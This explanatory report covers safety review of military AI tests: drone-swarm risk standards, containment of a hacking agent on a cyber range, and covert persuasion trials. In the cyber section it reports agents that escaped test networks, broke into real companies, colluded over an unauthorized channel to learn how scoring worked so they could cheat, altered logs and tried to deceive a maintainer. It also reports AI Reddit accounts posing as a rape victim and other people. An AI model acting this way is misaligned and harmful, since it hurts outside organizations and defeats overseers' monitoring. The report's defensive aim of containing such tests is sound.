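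The sponsor can also replace a supplier that refuses. In May 2026 the Pentagon widened its list of AI suppliers, which made it less dependent on any one company. Adapting a replacement model may take months, and a weaker model could make the test more dangerous, for instance if it followed the limits of the cyber range less reliably. The sponsor could also download a model whose maker has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without the maker's help.

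## Judging physical hazards

A range commander deciding whether Test A can go ahead needs an estimate of how many people the drones might hurt, and a limit to compare it with. American ranges have standard methods for both, which they developed for rockets, missiles and ordinary drones. The methods also work for an AI swarm, but they require the chance that the software sends a drone off the range, which is very hard to determine.

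### Limits on risk to people

Test ranges measure the danger to a group of people in expected casualties, the average number of people each run of a test would kill or seriously injure if the sponsor repeated it many times. If a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring two people and is otherwise harmless, its expected casualties are 0.002.

The best-known limits are in *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), or Standard 321, from the Range Commanders Council, a joint body of the American test ranges. Standard 321 limits each mission to 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, and no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. For people essential to the mission, who accept the danger voluntarily, the limit is three times as high for the group and ten times as high for each person.

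A range needs both a group limit and an individual limit on risk. A drone flight over a lone farmhouse might have only 0.00005 expected casualties, which is within the group limit. But if one person lives there, that person's risk is 50 times the individual limit.

The standard is advisory, and a range commander can accept a higher risk by documenting a waiver. If a range has an agreement with local government and has explained the standard to local officials, the agreement takes precedence. The town in Test A therefore has a reason to negotiate such an agreement.

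Standard 321's limits apply to rockets, artillery, missile intercepts, space launches and re-entry vehicles, but not to drones. For drones, it refers ranges to Standard 323, the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). Standard 323 requires that an experimental drone be expected to cause fewer than one casualty per million flight hours. A range can skip the calculation if it can keep the drone over land where nobody lives.

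If the range cannot contain the drone and has too little data to calculate the risk, the commander may rely on a qualitative judgement, but must understand its limitations and accept the remaining risk. The sponsor must drop the test unless there is a compelling need for it. This exception is wide because any new AI swarm will have flown too little for a reliable calculation, and a sponsor can usually argue that it needs the data.

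### The arithmetic for Test A

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

Expected casualties = number of drones × chance that each leaves the range × area in which it injures people × people per unit area

Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the range during a one-hour flight and coming down in the town. A drone that does so injures everyone within an area of 100 square metres, and the town has 500 people per square kilometre. Each such drone would then injure 0.05 people on average.

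| | One drone | 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties in a one-hour flight | 0.00005 | 0.0025 |
| Limit per mission in Standard 321 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Limit in Standard 323, counting each drone's hour separately | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |

Standard 323 applies, and both a single drone and the swarm are 50 times over its limit. Under Standard 321, a single drone would be within the limit and the swarm would be 25 times over it.

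The range commander should still compare the swarm with the limits in both Standard 321 and Standard 323. Standard 323 allows more expected casualties as the number of drones grows, because each drone adds flight hours. A swarm of 1,000 could meet that limit while causing almost 0.001 expected casualties in an hour, nearly ten times what Standard 321 allows for a whole mission.

The individual limit would not stop Test A. If the town covers 10 square kilometres and has 5,000 residents, and a stray drone is equally likely to hit any part of it, the swarm exposes each resident to a risk of about 1 in 2 million.

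These results depend on the assumptions. An area of 100 square metres is a circle reaching less than 6 metres from the point of impact, which is reasonable for a falling drone whose warhead does not explode. If the warhead explodes and injures people up to 30 metres away, the expected casualties are about 28 times higher. The formula also assumes that a stray drone comes down at random, but a drone that picks its own targets might misidentify a bus as a military truck and fly towards it. The sponsor can avoid both problems by using dummy warheads and removing the targeting software, but the test then provides less evidence.

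The Range Commanders Council accepts that the plausible values for a computed risk can span several orders of magnitude, even for rocket launches, which ranges have studied for decades. Its standard lets a range ignore this uncertainty only if the estimated risk is below one-third of the limit for the group. The estimate for a single drone from Test A is half the limit, so the drone would need closer analysis even under the more lenient standard.

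To meet Standard 321's limit, the sponsor would have to cut each drone's chance of escape from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25,000. Testers could try to demonstrate this by flying the drones many times without an escape. If the chance of an escape is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about three divided by *p*. Showing the required rate with 95% confidence therefore takes about 75,000 flights without an escape. Standard 323 would require a chance of 1 in 50,000 per hour, which would take about 150,000 hours of flying without an escape to show. The sponsor would also have to fly the drones somewhere else to avoid endangering the same town.

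### Fences, empty land and flight termination

No sponsor will fly a prototype 75,000 times before its first real test. But if a failing drone cannot reach anyone, the range does not need to know how often the software fails. Under Standard 321, ranges should aim to contain the hazard completely, and fall back on calculated risk only if containment would prevent the mission.

Distance is the simplest barrier. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour on a 15-minute battery cannot get more than about 25 kilometres from its launch point in still air, whatever its software does. The sponsor of Test A could fit smaller batteries or launch from the far side of the range. Fences and patrols help keep people out of the danger area, but they don't stop a drone from leaving it.

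Some countries don't have enough empty land to keep weapons tests far from people. Feller and Maharik's *Risk Criteria for High-Performance Weapons* notes that the United States had set aside 6,107 square miles for tests at White Sands, while all of Israel before 1967 covered 8,031. It argues that small countries cannot insist on absolute safety if they want to carry out vital tests.

If a drone could reach people, the range can require a flight termination system, which ends the flight before the drone reaches them. In a typical system, safety staff track the drone with instruments separate from its own navigation. If the drone crosses a set boundary, they send a radio command to a receiver on board, which cuts the motor, opens a parachute or sets off a small charge. The receiver has its own power supply, and the flight software cannot override it.

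Suppose such a system fails once in 100 attempts, and its failures are independent of the AI's. The chance that a drone leaves the range and the system fails to stop it is then 1 in 100,000. The swarm's expected casualties fall from 0.0025 to 0.000025, which is within both limits. Engineers can show a failure rate of 1 in 100 with about 300 successful trials, many of them on the ground. They would still need roughly 3,000 flights to support the claim that the AI strays only once in 1,000.

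Multiplying the two probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If the autopilot and the termination system used the same GPS receiver, one false signal could send a drone towards the town and also hide that it had left the range. Jamming can cause a similar problem. A safe design cuts the motor when the termination receiver loses its signal, so realistic jamming could bring down the whole swarm. The sponsor may have to leave the termination frequency unjammed, which makes the test less realistic.

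Termination is also dangerous because the drone falls to the ground. The range must set the line far enough inside its boundary that the wreckage lands on the range. Safety staff cannot watch each of 50 drones at once, so they would need equipment that detects every crossing and sends the termination command automatically. The Range Commanders Council warns that new vehicles may exceed a range's capacity to provide an extra layer of safety, and a fast swarm could easily do so.

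A software routine that flies a drone home when it loses contact with its operators is a weaker safeguard. In August 2010, a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact during a test flight in Maryland. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington instead of following its programmed procedure. The operators regained control from another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault and grounded its other Fire Scouts. The aircraft did not use machine learning, but AI-controlled drones could fail in the same way. Standard 323 requires ranges that rely on such routines to verify that the routines keep the drone inside its assigned airspace.

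### Who signs for the remaining risk

The weapon's program office also needs a risk acceptance before the test exposes anyone to a known hazard. It rates the hazard using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E.

Engineers first rate how severe an accident could be. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, leave someone permanently and totally disabled, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, and a marginal one could cause someone to miss a day's work. Anything less is negligible. The standard has separate criteria for environmental damage. Engineers then rate the accident's probability, from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give the level of risk.

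| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must sign for it. According to a 2012 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the program manager signs for low and medium risks, and the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, signs for serious ones. High risks go to the top acquisition official of the military service or agency. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007) identified this official as an assistant secretary. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

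The Pentagon has since moved its engineering rules into *DoDI 5000.88* (2020). The Air Force was still using the same ranks when its *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) called for a database of the high and serious risks that these officials had accepted.

Some test centres can decide for themselves whether to accept a risk. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a U.S. Air Force test centre, the commander can accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the complex. Higher safety offices learn of the decision within five working days, which may be after the test is over.

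In Test A, a drone that hit the town could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The probability is more debatable. For a single flight with expected casualties of 0.0025, an engineer could reasonably choose "remote", which the standard describes as unlikely but possible. If the sponsor plans 100 such flights, the chance of hurting someone rises to about one in five, and "occasional" is the better description. That change raises the risk from serious to high, so a more senior official makes the decision. A reviewer should therefore check how many flights the rating covers.

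MIL-STD-882E sets no level of risk at which a test must stop. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The officials who accept the risk are responsible for buying the weapon, and the users' representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to it. No command is responsible for people in nearby towns, so the range commander's limits are their main protection.

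### What learned software does to the method

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the history of similar pumps. MIL-STD-882E does not let them do this for software, because most software is specific to its application. Instead, they rate software by how much control it has. The highest category, "autonomous", covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when no person or other device can be relied on to detect a fault and intervene safely. If such software could cause a catastrophic accident, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They must record anything they leave out as part of the system's risk.

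Analysing the code reveals little about a neural network. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it can be free of errors even if the swarm misidentifies a public road as part of the range. The swarm's behaviour depends on the learned weights. There may be millions of them, and nobody can read them like instructions. Many AI models also fail in brittle and unintuitive ways when their data are noisy or corrupted, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), and theory does not yet explain this well. A program office could therefore complete every required analysis and still not know when the drones will stray.

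Engineers often calculate the chance of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that shows how failures of separate parts combine. A Pentagon handbook quoted in a 2018 NDIA presentation tells them to assume that software will fail unless an analysis shows otherwise. For Test A, this means assuming that all 50 drones head for the town. Without other safeguards, the expected casualties would be 2.5. To meet Standard 323, the termination system would have to fail less than once in 50,000 attempts. That is almost as hard to demonstrate as the reliability of the AI, so the range would also need to put distance between the drones and the town.

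The simple formula also hides the risk that the whole swarm fails together. The 50 drones probably run copies of the same network, so whatever confuses one may confuse them all. If they fail independently, there is about a 5% chance that at least one escapes, and several rarely escape together. If they always fail together, the chance of any escape is only 0.1%, but all 50 then reach the town and injure two or three people on average. The expected casualties are 0.0025 in both cases. Standard 321 has separate criteria for catastrophes, partly because a small accident and a rarer but larger one can have the same expected casualties.

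Shared failures also make evidence slower to collect. If the drones fail independently, 1,500 flights of the full swarm provide the 75,000 drone flights needed to meet Standard 321's limit. If they fail together, each swarm flight counts as only one trial, and 75,000 swarm flights at one a day would take more than 200 years.

Retraining also restarts the count, because the earlier flights tested a different model. According to the 2012 NDIA presentation, a risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, so a retrained swarm should need a new signature. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Safety staff cannot repeat thousands of flights at that speed. The sponsor can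 freeze the model until the test ends, or the range can rely on barriers that an update cannot affect, such as the size of the battery.

Pentagon specialists recognize that the method needs work. According to a speaker's slides published by NDIA in 2023, MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI and a revision was under way. A 2024 NDIA presentation described a working group that was assigned to review and update the standard's requirements and to consider whether a non-government standard would meet the Pentagon's needs. The Army's aviation and missile safety office also thinks risk techniques and criteria need adapting, according to DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the first change to the 2012 text, was still the current edition of the standard in June 2026.

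### Safety pilots and safety drivers

In many early tests, a person on board can switch off the AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, tested a program for aerial dogfights this way. The program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation. When it flew a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board, pilots switched it off and ended the test in response to many of the unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers. This account comes from Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, not from an accident investigation. It suggests that good results in simulation are weak evidence that a system is safe to fly. It also shows how much a test can depend on an onboard pilot, which the small drones in Test A could not carry.

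A person who only has to watch may stop paying attention. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver was looking at her phone. This was a civilian test, but the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation gave the public more detail than it usually gets about a military one. The board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

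The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it when its software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. This removed a safeguard that did not depend on the software being tested. The board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers contributed. It also criticized the state of Arizona, which had no process for approving such tests on safety grounds.

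## Judging cyber hazards

A range can protect a town from the drones in Test A by moving the launch site or fitting smaller batteries. Neither measure helps with Test B, in which an AI agent practises breaking into computers on a cyber range, because if the agent gets out, a computer on another continent may be as exposed as one next door. The reviewer also has no equivalent of expected casualties, because no standard sets how many outside computers a test may compromise, or how to weigh a hospital's server against a home printer.

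### Why the range method fails for software

The range method starts with the area where debris could land and counts the people in it. Software has no such area, because the computers it can reach depend on how networks connect and which flaws their owners have not fixed. Nobody can list the victims in advance, so nobody can warn them, move them or ask for their consent.

The Morris worm of November 1988 is the closest historical case to Test B because it was an experiment, not an attack. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto other people's computers without their permission to show how weak computer security was. He meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it. The extra copies slowed or crashed computers across the United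 States. A common estimate, little more than a guess, was that 6,000 computers were affected, about a tenth of the internet at the time. A friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

Stuxnet was an attack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Its developers wrote it to do damage only where it found the plant's particular equipment, and that limit largely worked. They had much less control over its spread. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, and the American oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet on its network. The sponsor of Test B might promise similar limits on damage, but an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to limit than a program whose developers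 fixed every condition beforehand.

NotPetya was also an attack, released in Ukraine in June 2017 by the Russian military, according to the American and British governments. Within hours it had disabled computers at companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya relied partly on a hacking tool that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had reportedly developed and then lost. Unlike a drone that crashes outside its test range, software that leaves a cyber range can still work, and anyone who finds a copy can study, alter and reuse it.

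Another government may also mistake a leak for an attack. If engineers abroad find American military software in a power company's network, they cannot see the test plan that explains it, and their government may reasonably conclude that the United States is preparing to cut off the electricity. The software may also go unnoticed for months, so the damage and the diplomatic dispute can begin long after the test has ended and its staff have left.

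### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026 several organizations disclosed that AI agents had reached real computers during tests of their hacking skills. These tests were civilian but closely resembled Test B.

In the most serious case, OpenAI was giving its agents hacking exercises on a network meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's technical report. No person had told them to attack the company. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories.

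The agents were supposed to work separately. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the exercise's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, another independent group.

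OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and others reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking exercises, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. By 4 July the agents had overloaded and disabled part of the research network. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the exercises on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating.

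OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it identified its agents as the likely source of the break-in and told Hugging Face, which had already discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Redwood and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, so the explanation of why those failed comes from OpenAI, with help from advisers it engaged.

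OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models entered the systems of three organizations. In four, a model was looking for a fictional company and entered the systems of a real one with the same name, where it gained access to several hundred rows of data. In another, a model released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that had never been a target, and the model then went further into that company's systems. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that it was real.

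Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Irregular also ran tests for other developers, with similar results:

- Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked an outside company after Irregular's mistake gave it internet access, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.
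- OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, notes that this was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.
- Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies in May. It had not announced this because it believed that the companies had come to no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

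Irregular says it has fixed the known problems. Its role should still worry anyone reviewing a military test, because a contractor's fault can recur in the tests of every sponsor that hires it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

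| Who was testing | Effect on outsiders | When it happened | When the testers found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face; use of accounts on four other services | Mainly 11–13 July | 19–20 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Break-ins at three organizations | April onwards | 24 July |
| Google, with Irregular | Break-ins at three companies | May | Irregular told developers in late July |
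| Meta, with Irregular | Break-in at one company | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; announced on 5 August |
| AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm | 25–28 July | 28 July |

AISI appears to be the only one of these testers that stopped the activity against outsiders while it was still going on.

### How far an escape could spread

Suppose the agent in Test B compromises one computer outside the cyber range, and each compromised computer leads on average to *R* others. The first computer leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is less than 1, the sum has a simple form:

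Expected total = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

| *R* | Expected number of compromised computers from one escape |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

In practice the supply of vulnerable computers sets a limit, but for widely used software there may be millions of them.

The result is very sensitive to errors when *R* is close to 1. If a sponsor estimates 0.9 and the true value is 0.95, there will be twice as many victims as expected. If the true value is 1.1, the sponsor has no useful estimate of the number of victims. *R* is also difficult to measure, because a trial on the cyber range shows how the agent spreads among computers that the range's staff have chosen and set up, which may be easier or harder to enter than those outside.

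Anthropic's model that scanned about 9,000 targets entered one system. If it had left a copy of itself there, and each copy had done the same, *R* would have been roughly 1. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the test, and most ordinary computers could not run a large AI model. The more likely danger is that the agent writes a small program that can run almost anywhere and keeps spreading after staff have switched the agent off.

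An earlier escape that died out by itself gives a sponsor only weak evidence that another would too, because *R* is an average and some compromised computers lead to no others. If the number of computers each one compromises follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of escapes die out early even when *R* is 1.5.

The formula also leaves out speed. If *R* is 2 and each step takes an hour, 3 computers are compromised after one hour and about 2,000 after ten. The eight days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first alert would have been far too long for anything that spread this way.

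### The chance of an unsanctioned action

Suppose the sponsor of Test B plans 20 runs. At AISI's rate, each run has a 10 in 122 chance of including an unsanctioned action. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one includes such an action is 1 − (112/122)^20, or about 82%.

That figure may not apply to Test B. AISI's agents had an open internet connection, whereas agents on a sealed cyber range could attempt the same actions without reaching anyone outside it. The missing safeguards may also have raised the rate substantially. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. If AISI's rate fell by that much, the chance of an unsanctioned action in 20 runs would be less than 2%. But the sponsor of a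 military hacking test probably wants to know what the agent can do with its safeguards off.

The rate also depends on the model. AISI tested seven models. Of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Source of the rate | Runs with an incident | Chance of at least one in 20 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 82% |
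| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 99% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 44% |
| Anthropic's review of its own tests | 6 of 141,006 | 0.09% |

Anthropic's rate is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's, partly because Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. A sponsor who wants approval will prefer Anthropic's figure. The reviewer should ask which earlier tests had the same model, internet access and safeguards as the proposed one, and treat the rate as unknown if none did.

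AISI's runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If one bad run makes others more likely, then at the same average rate, fewer batches of 20 runs will have any incident, but those that do will have more of them. The sponsor of Test B can reduce this dependence by wiping the range between runs.

An unsanctioned action does not always compromise a computer, so for a rough estimate, suppose that the agent compromises one outside computer in one in ten of the runs with unsanctioned actions. At AISI's rate, 20 runs would then lead to about 0.16 initial compromises on average. If *R* is 0.9, the expected total is about 1.6 computers. A barrier that fails to contain the agent once in 1,000 times would cut this to 0.0016, which most people would probably accept.

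If *R* is above 1, the same barrier is much less reassuring. With a million vulnerable computers within reach, the expected total could be as high as 160 even though an escape is very unlikely. A reviewer who cannot rule out an *R* above 1 should therefore put little weight on estimates of how well the agent behaves and concentrate on whether it can escape at all.

### What to demand before the test

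A reviewer should first check that the cyber range is physically separate, with no cable or radio link to any other network. OpenAI relied on software to keep its agents off the internet, and the agents found flaws in that software. Physical separation can also fail. The control computers at the Iranian plant reportedly had no internet connection, but Stuxnet probably reached them on portable drives. Staff should therefore load everything the agent needs before the test, and erase or destroy any drive before it leaves the range.

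Separation makes a test less realistic. AISI allowed internet access partly so that its agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The sponsor of Test B can put copies of common tools and websites on the range, but the agent may still perform worse than it would outside. If the model runs only on its maker's servers, the range would need a link to them, which would break the separation, so the sponsor must either get a copy to run on the range or choose a different model.

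Before the first run and after every change, someone who didn't build the range should check its configuration by trying to reach systems outside it from each machine the agent can use. Anthropic and Irregular were both unaware of the open connection, so a written assurance from either would have been wrong, though given in good faith. The checker should also make sure that no fictional target shares its name with a real organization, a coincidence that contributed to break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models.

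The same person should confirm that the agent can complete its tasks by the intended route. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. AISI found that faulty instructions in some runs had made the task look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Agents should have clear limits and permission to give up. These measures make trouble less likely but cannot replace separation, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

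People outside the test team should monitor the agent, using records that it cannot alter. The agents in the OpenAI case changed some activity logs, according to Greenblatt, though not the ones that investigators relied on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring it had in July did not cover these exercises. AISI caught its agents only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The outside monitors also need the authority to stop a run, since the alert of 27 June achieved nothing after the staff on call decided to let the run continue.

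The sponsor should rehearse the shutdown before the test. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is too slow for Test B. If *R* is 2 and each step takes 10 minutes, 15 computers are compromised after half an hour. Staff should disconnect first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm on a cyber range wastes only some testing time. Someone outside the sponsor's team should have to agree before the test restarts. Before OpenAI resumed its exercises on 7 July, such a person might have asked whether anyone understood what the agents had been doing.

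Finally, the plan should name a person who will notify the victims. Anthropic told the affected organizations three days after it found the incidents. The two it had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything themselves. The companies that Gemini entered in May may have waited much longer. Google says it made sure they knew, but Irregular notified developers only in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. The Senate's proposed incident repository could help later reviewers, but it would not warn a hospital that someone else's software was on its server.

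Secrecy makes this duty harder for the military. An officer who needs permission to admit that a test took place may spend days getting it while the software spreads. The sponsor should decide before the test what the named person may tell victims, including foreign ones. If the agent discovers a flaw in widely used software, the government also has to decide whether to tell the manufacturer, which it normally does through the interagency Vulnerabilities Equities Process. NotPetya is a good argument for telling the manufacturer if there is any chance that the agent's work has leaked.

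With all these measures in place, a range operator could reasonably let Test B go ahead, provided the agent has no route to an outside network. If the sponsor wants a live internet connection and cannot put a credible limit on *R*, the operator should refuse, however well the agent behaved in earlier runs.

### Who authorizes a military cyber test

No single American official approves every military cyber test. On a closed range, the sponsor plans the event and the range's operators agree to host it. The Pentagon's main facility for this work, the National Cyber Range Complex, belongs to its Test Resource Management Center, which answers to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The range's operators are therefore separate from most sponsors, but they work under an official whose job is to promote new military technology. An authorizing official must also approve any connection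 to a Pentagon network. If Test B is part of an operational test of a major program, the operational test director must approve the plan, but only for its adequacy.

Some tests use red teams, which imitate enemy hackers, to find weaknesses in military networks that are in daily use. The Pentagon requires these teams to be certified and to follow ground rules agreed with those responsible for the network. The rules usually list the systems the team must leave alone and name someone who can call off the attack. These rules rely on people to remember the list and respond to an order to stop. An AI agent working on the same network would need technical barriers around the forbidden systems.

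A private company can also agree to let the military test its network, but it can consent only for its own systems, not for customers' or suppliers' computers that the agent might reach from there.

### When a test becomes an operation

A cyber test becomes an operation when the sponsor intends the agent to enter or affect computers whose owners have not agreed, even if the sponsor calls it an experiment. Congress makes a similar distinction in its rules on reporting cyber operations, which exempt training exercises if every country where the military intends them to have effects has consented.

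Operations need approval through a different chain of command. Title 10 lets the Secretary of Defense conduct them "when appropriately authorized", and U.S. Cyber Command carries out most of them. Under a 2012 directive by President Obama, which later leaked, the President had to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which reportedly lets the President delegate more of these decisions to the Secretary. Neither policy lets a range operator or program manager approve an operation. The government may have changed the rules since 2018, so a reviewer should ask a Pentagon lawyer with the right clearance for the current text.

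Ordinary criminal law also applies to people who run tests. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally entering a computer without authorization. It exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but does not mention weapons tests. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction under this law because he had meant to enter the computers, even though he had not meant to cause damage. A military customer's request may not protect a contractor that releases an agent onto other people's systems.

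An accidental escape does not fit either category well. Nobody approved it as an operation or intended any effect outside the range. But once the staff know the agent is in someone else's computer, letting it continue is a deliberate choice. The reviewer should state in the approval that permission for the test ends at that point, and that only officials who can authorize an operation may let the agent continue.

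The sponsor may not even be allowed to remove the agent's software from a stranger's computer, because that means entering the computer again, and a sponsor with good intentions still lacks the owner's consent. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission before it removed malicious code from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed it. If a copy from Test B reached a computer abroad, an American court's permission might not satisfy that country's government, which could regard the clean-up as a second intrusion.

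## Judging tests that influence what people believe

Test B can run on a sealed network, but Test C has to involve the public because its sponsor wants to know whether AI-written messages persuade real social media users. The hazard in Test C is that a message changes somebody's opinion, which is the result the sponsor hopes for and not a malfunction like a drone hitting a house.

### Hazards of an information test

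The subjects of an information test may never learn that it took place, whereas people who live near a drone range can see the fence and the warning notices. Asking their permission first can spoil the result, because people who know someone is trying to persuade them may read more critically or give the answers they think the testers want. The sponsor therefore has a scientific reason for secrecy, but secrecy also keeps the subjects from refusing or complaining.

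Test messages can also spread to people the testers did not choose and cannot trace, because readers can copy a post or repeat it to friends. Once someone believes a false message, nobody can stop its effects the way safety staff can cut a drone's motor. The testers can delete the post and publish a correction, but some readers will miss the correction and others will not believe it.

Some of the harm falls on a community. If members of a health forum discover that several fellow patients were software, they may stop trusting the real ones. That loss of trust has no accepted unit of measurement, so a sponsor can easily leave it out of a risk assessment. A reviewer can at least ask which community would be harmed and whether the sponsor has consulted the people who run that community.

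Information tests are easy to confuse with influence operations, and researchers can run them with or without consent. In a volunteer trial, people agree to take part in research, though they may not know which messages come from an AI model. In a covert trial, testers measure how messages affect real users who haven't consented. In an influence operation, a government sends messages because it wants people to believe them. The messages could be identical in all three cases, but who can refuse them differs. Test C as proposed is a covert trial.

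### The Zurich trial on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert trial from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. These credits gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. Their AI models commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that remained after they discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 AI comments.

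Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Some comments also drew on personal details, such as age and political views, that another model had guessed from a user's earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the trial public on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it.

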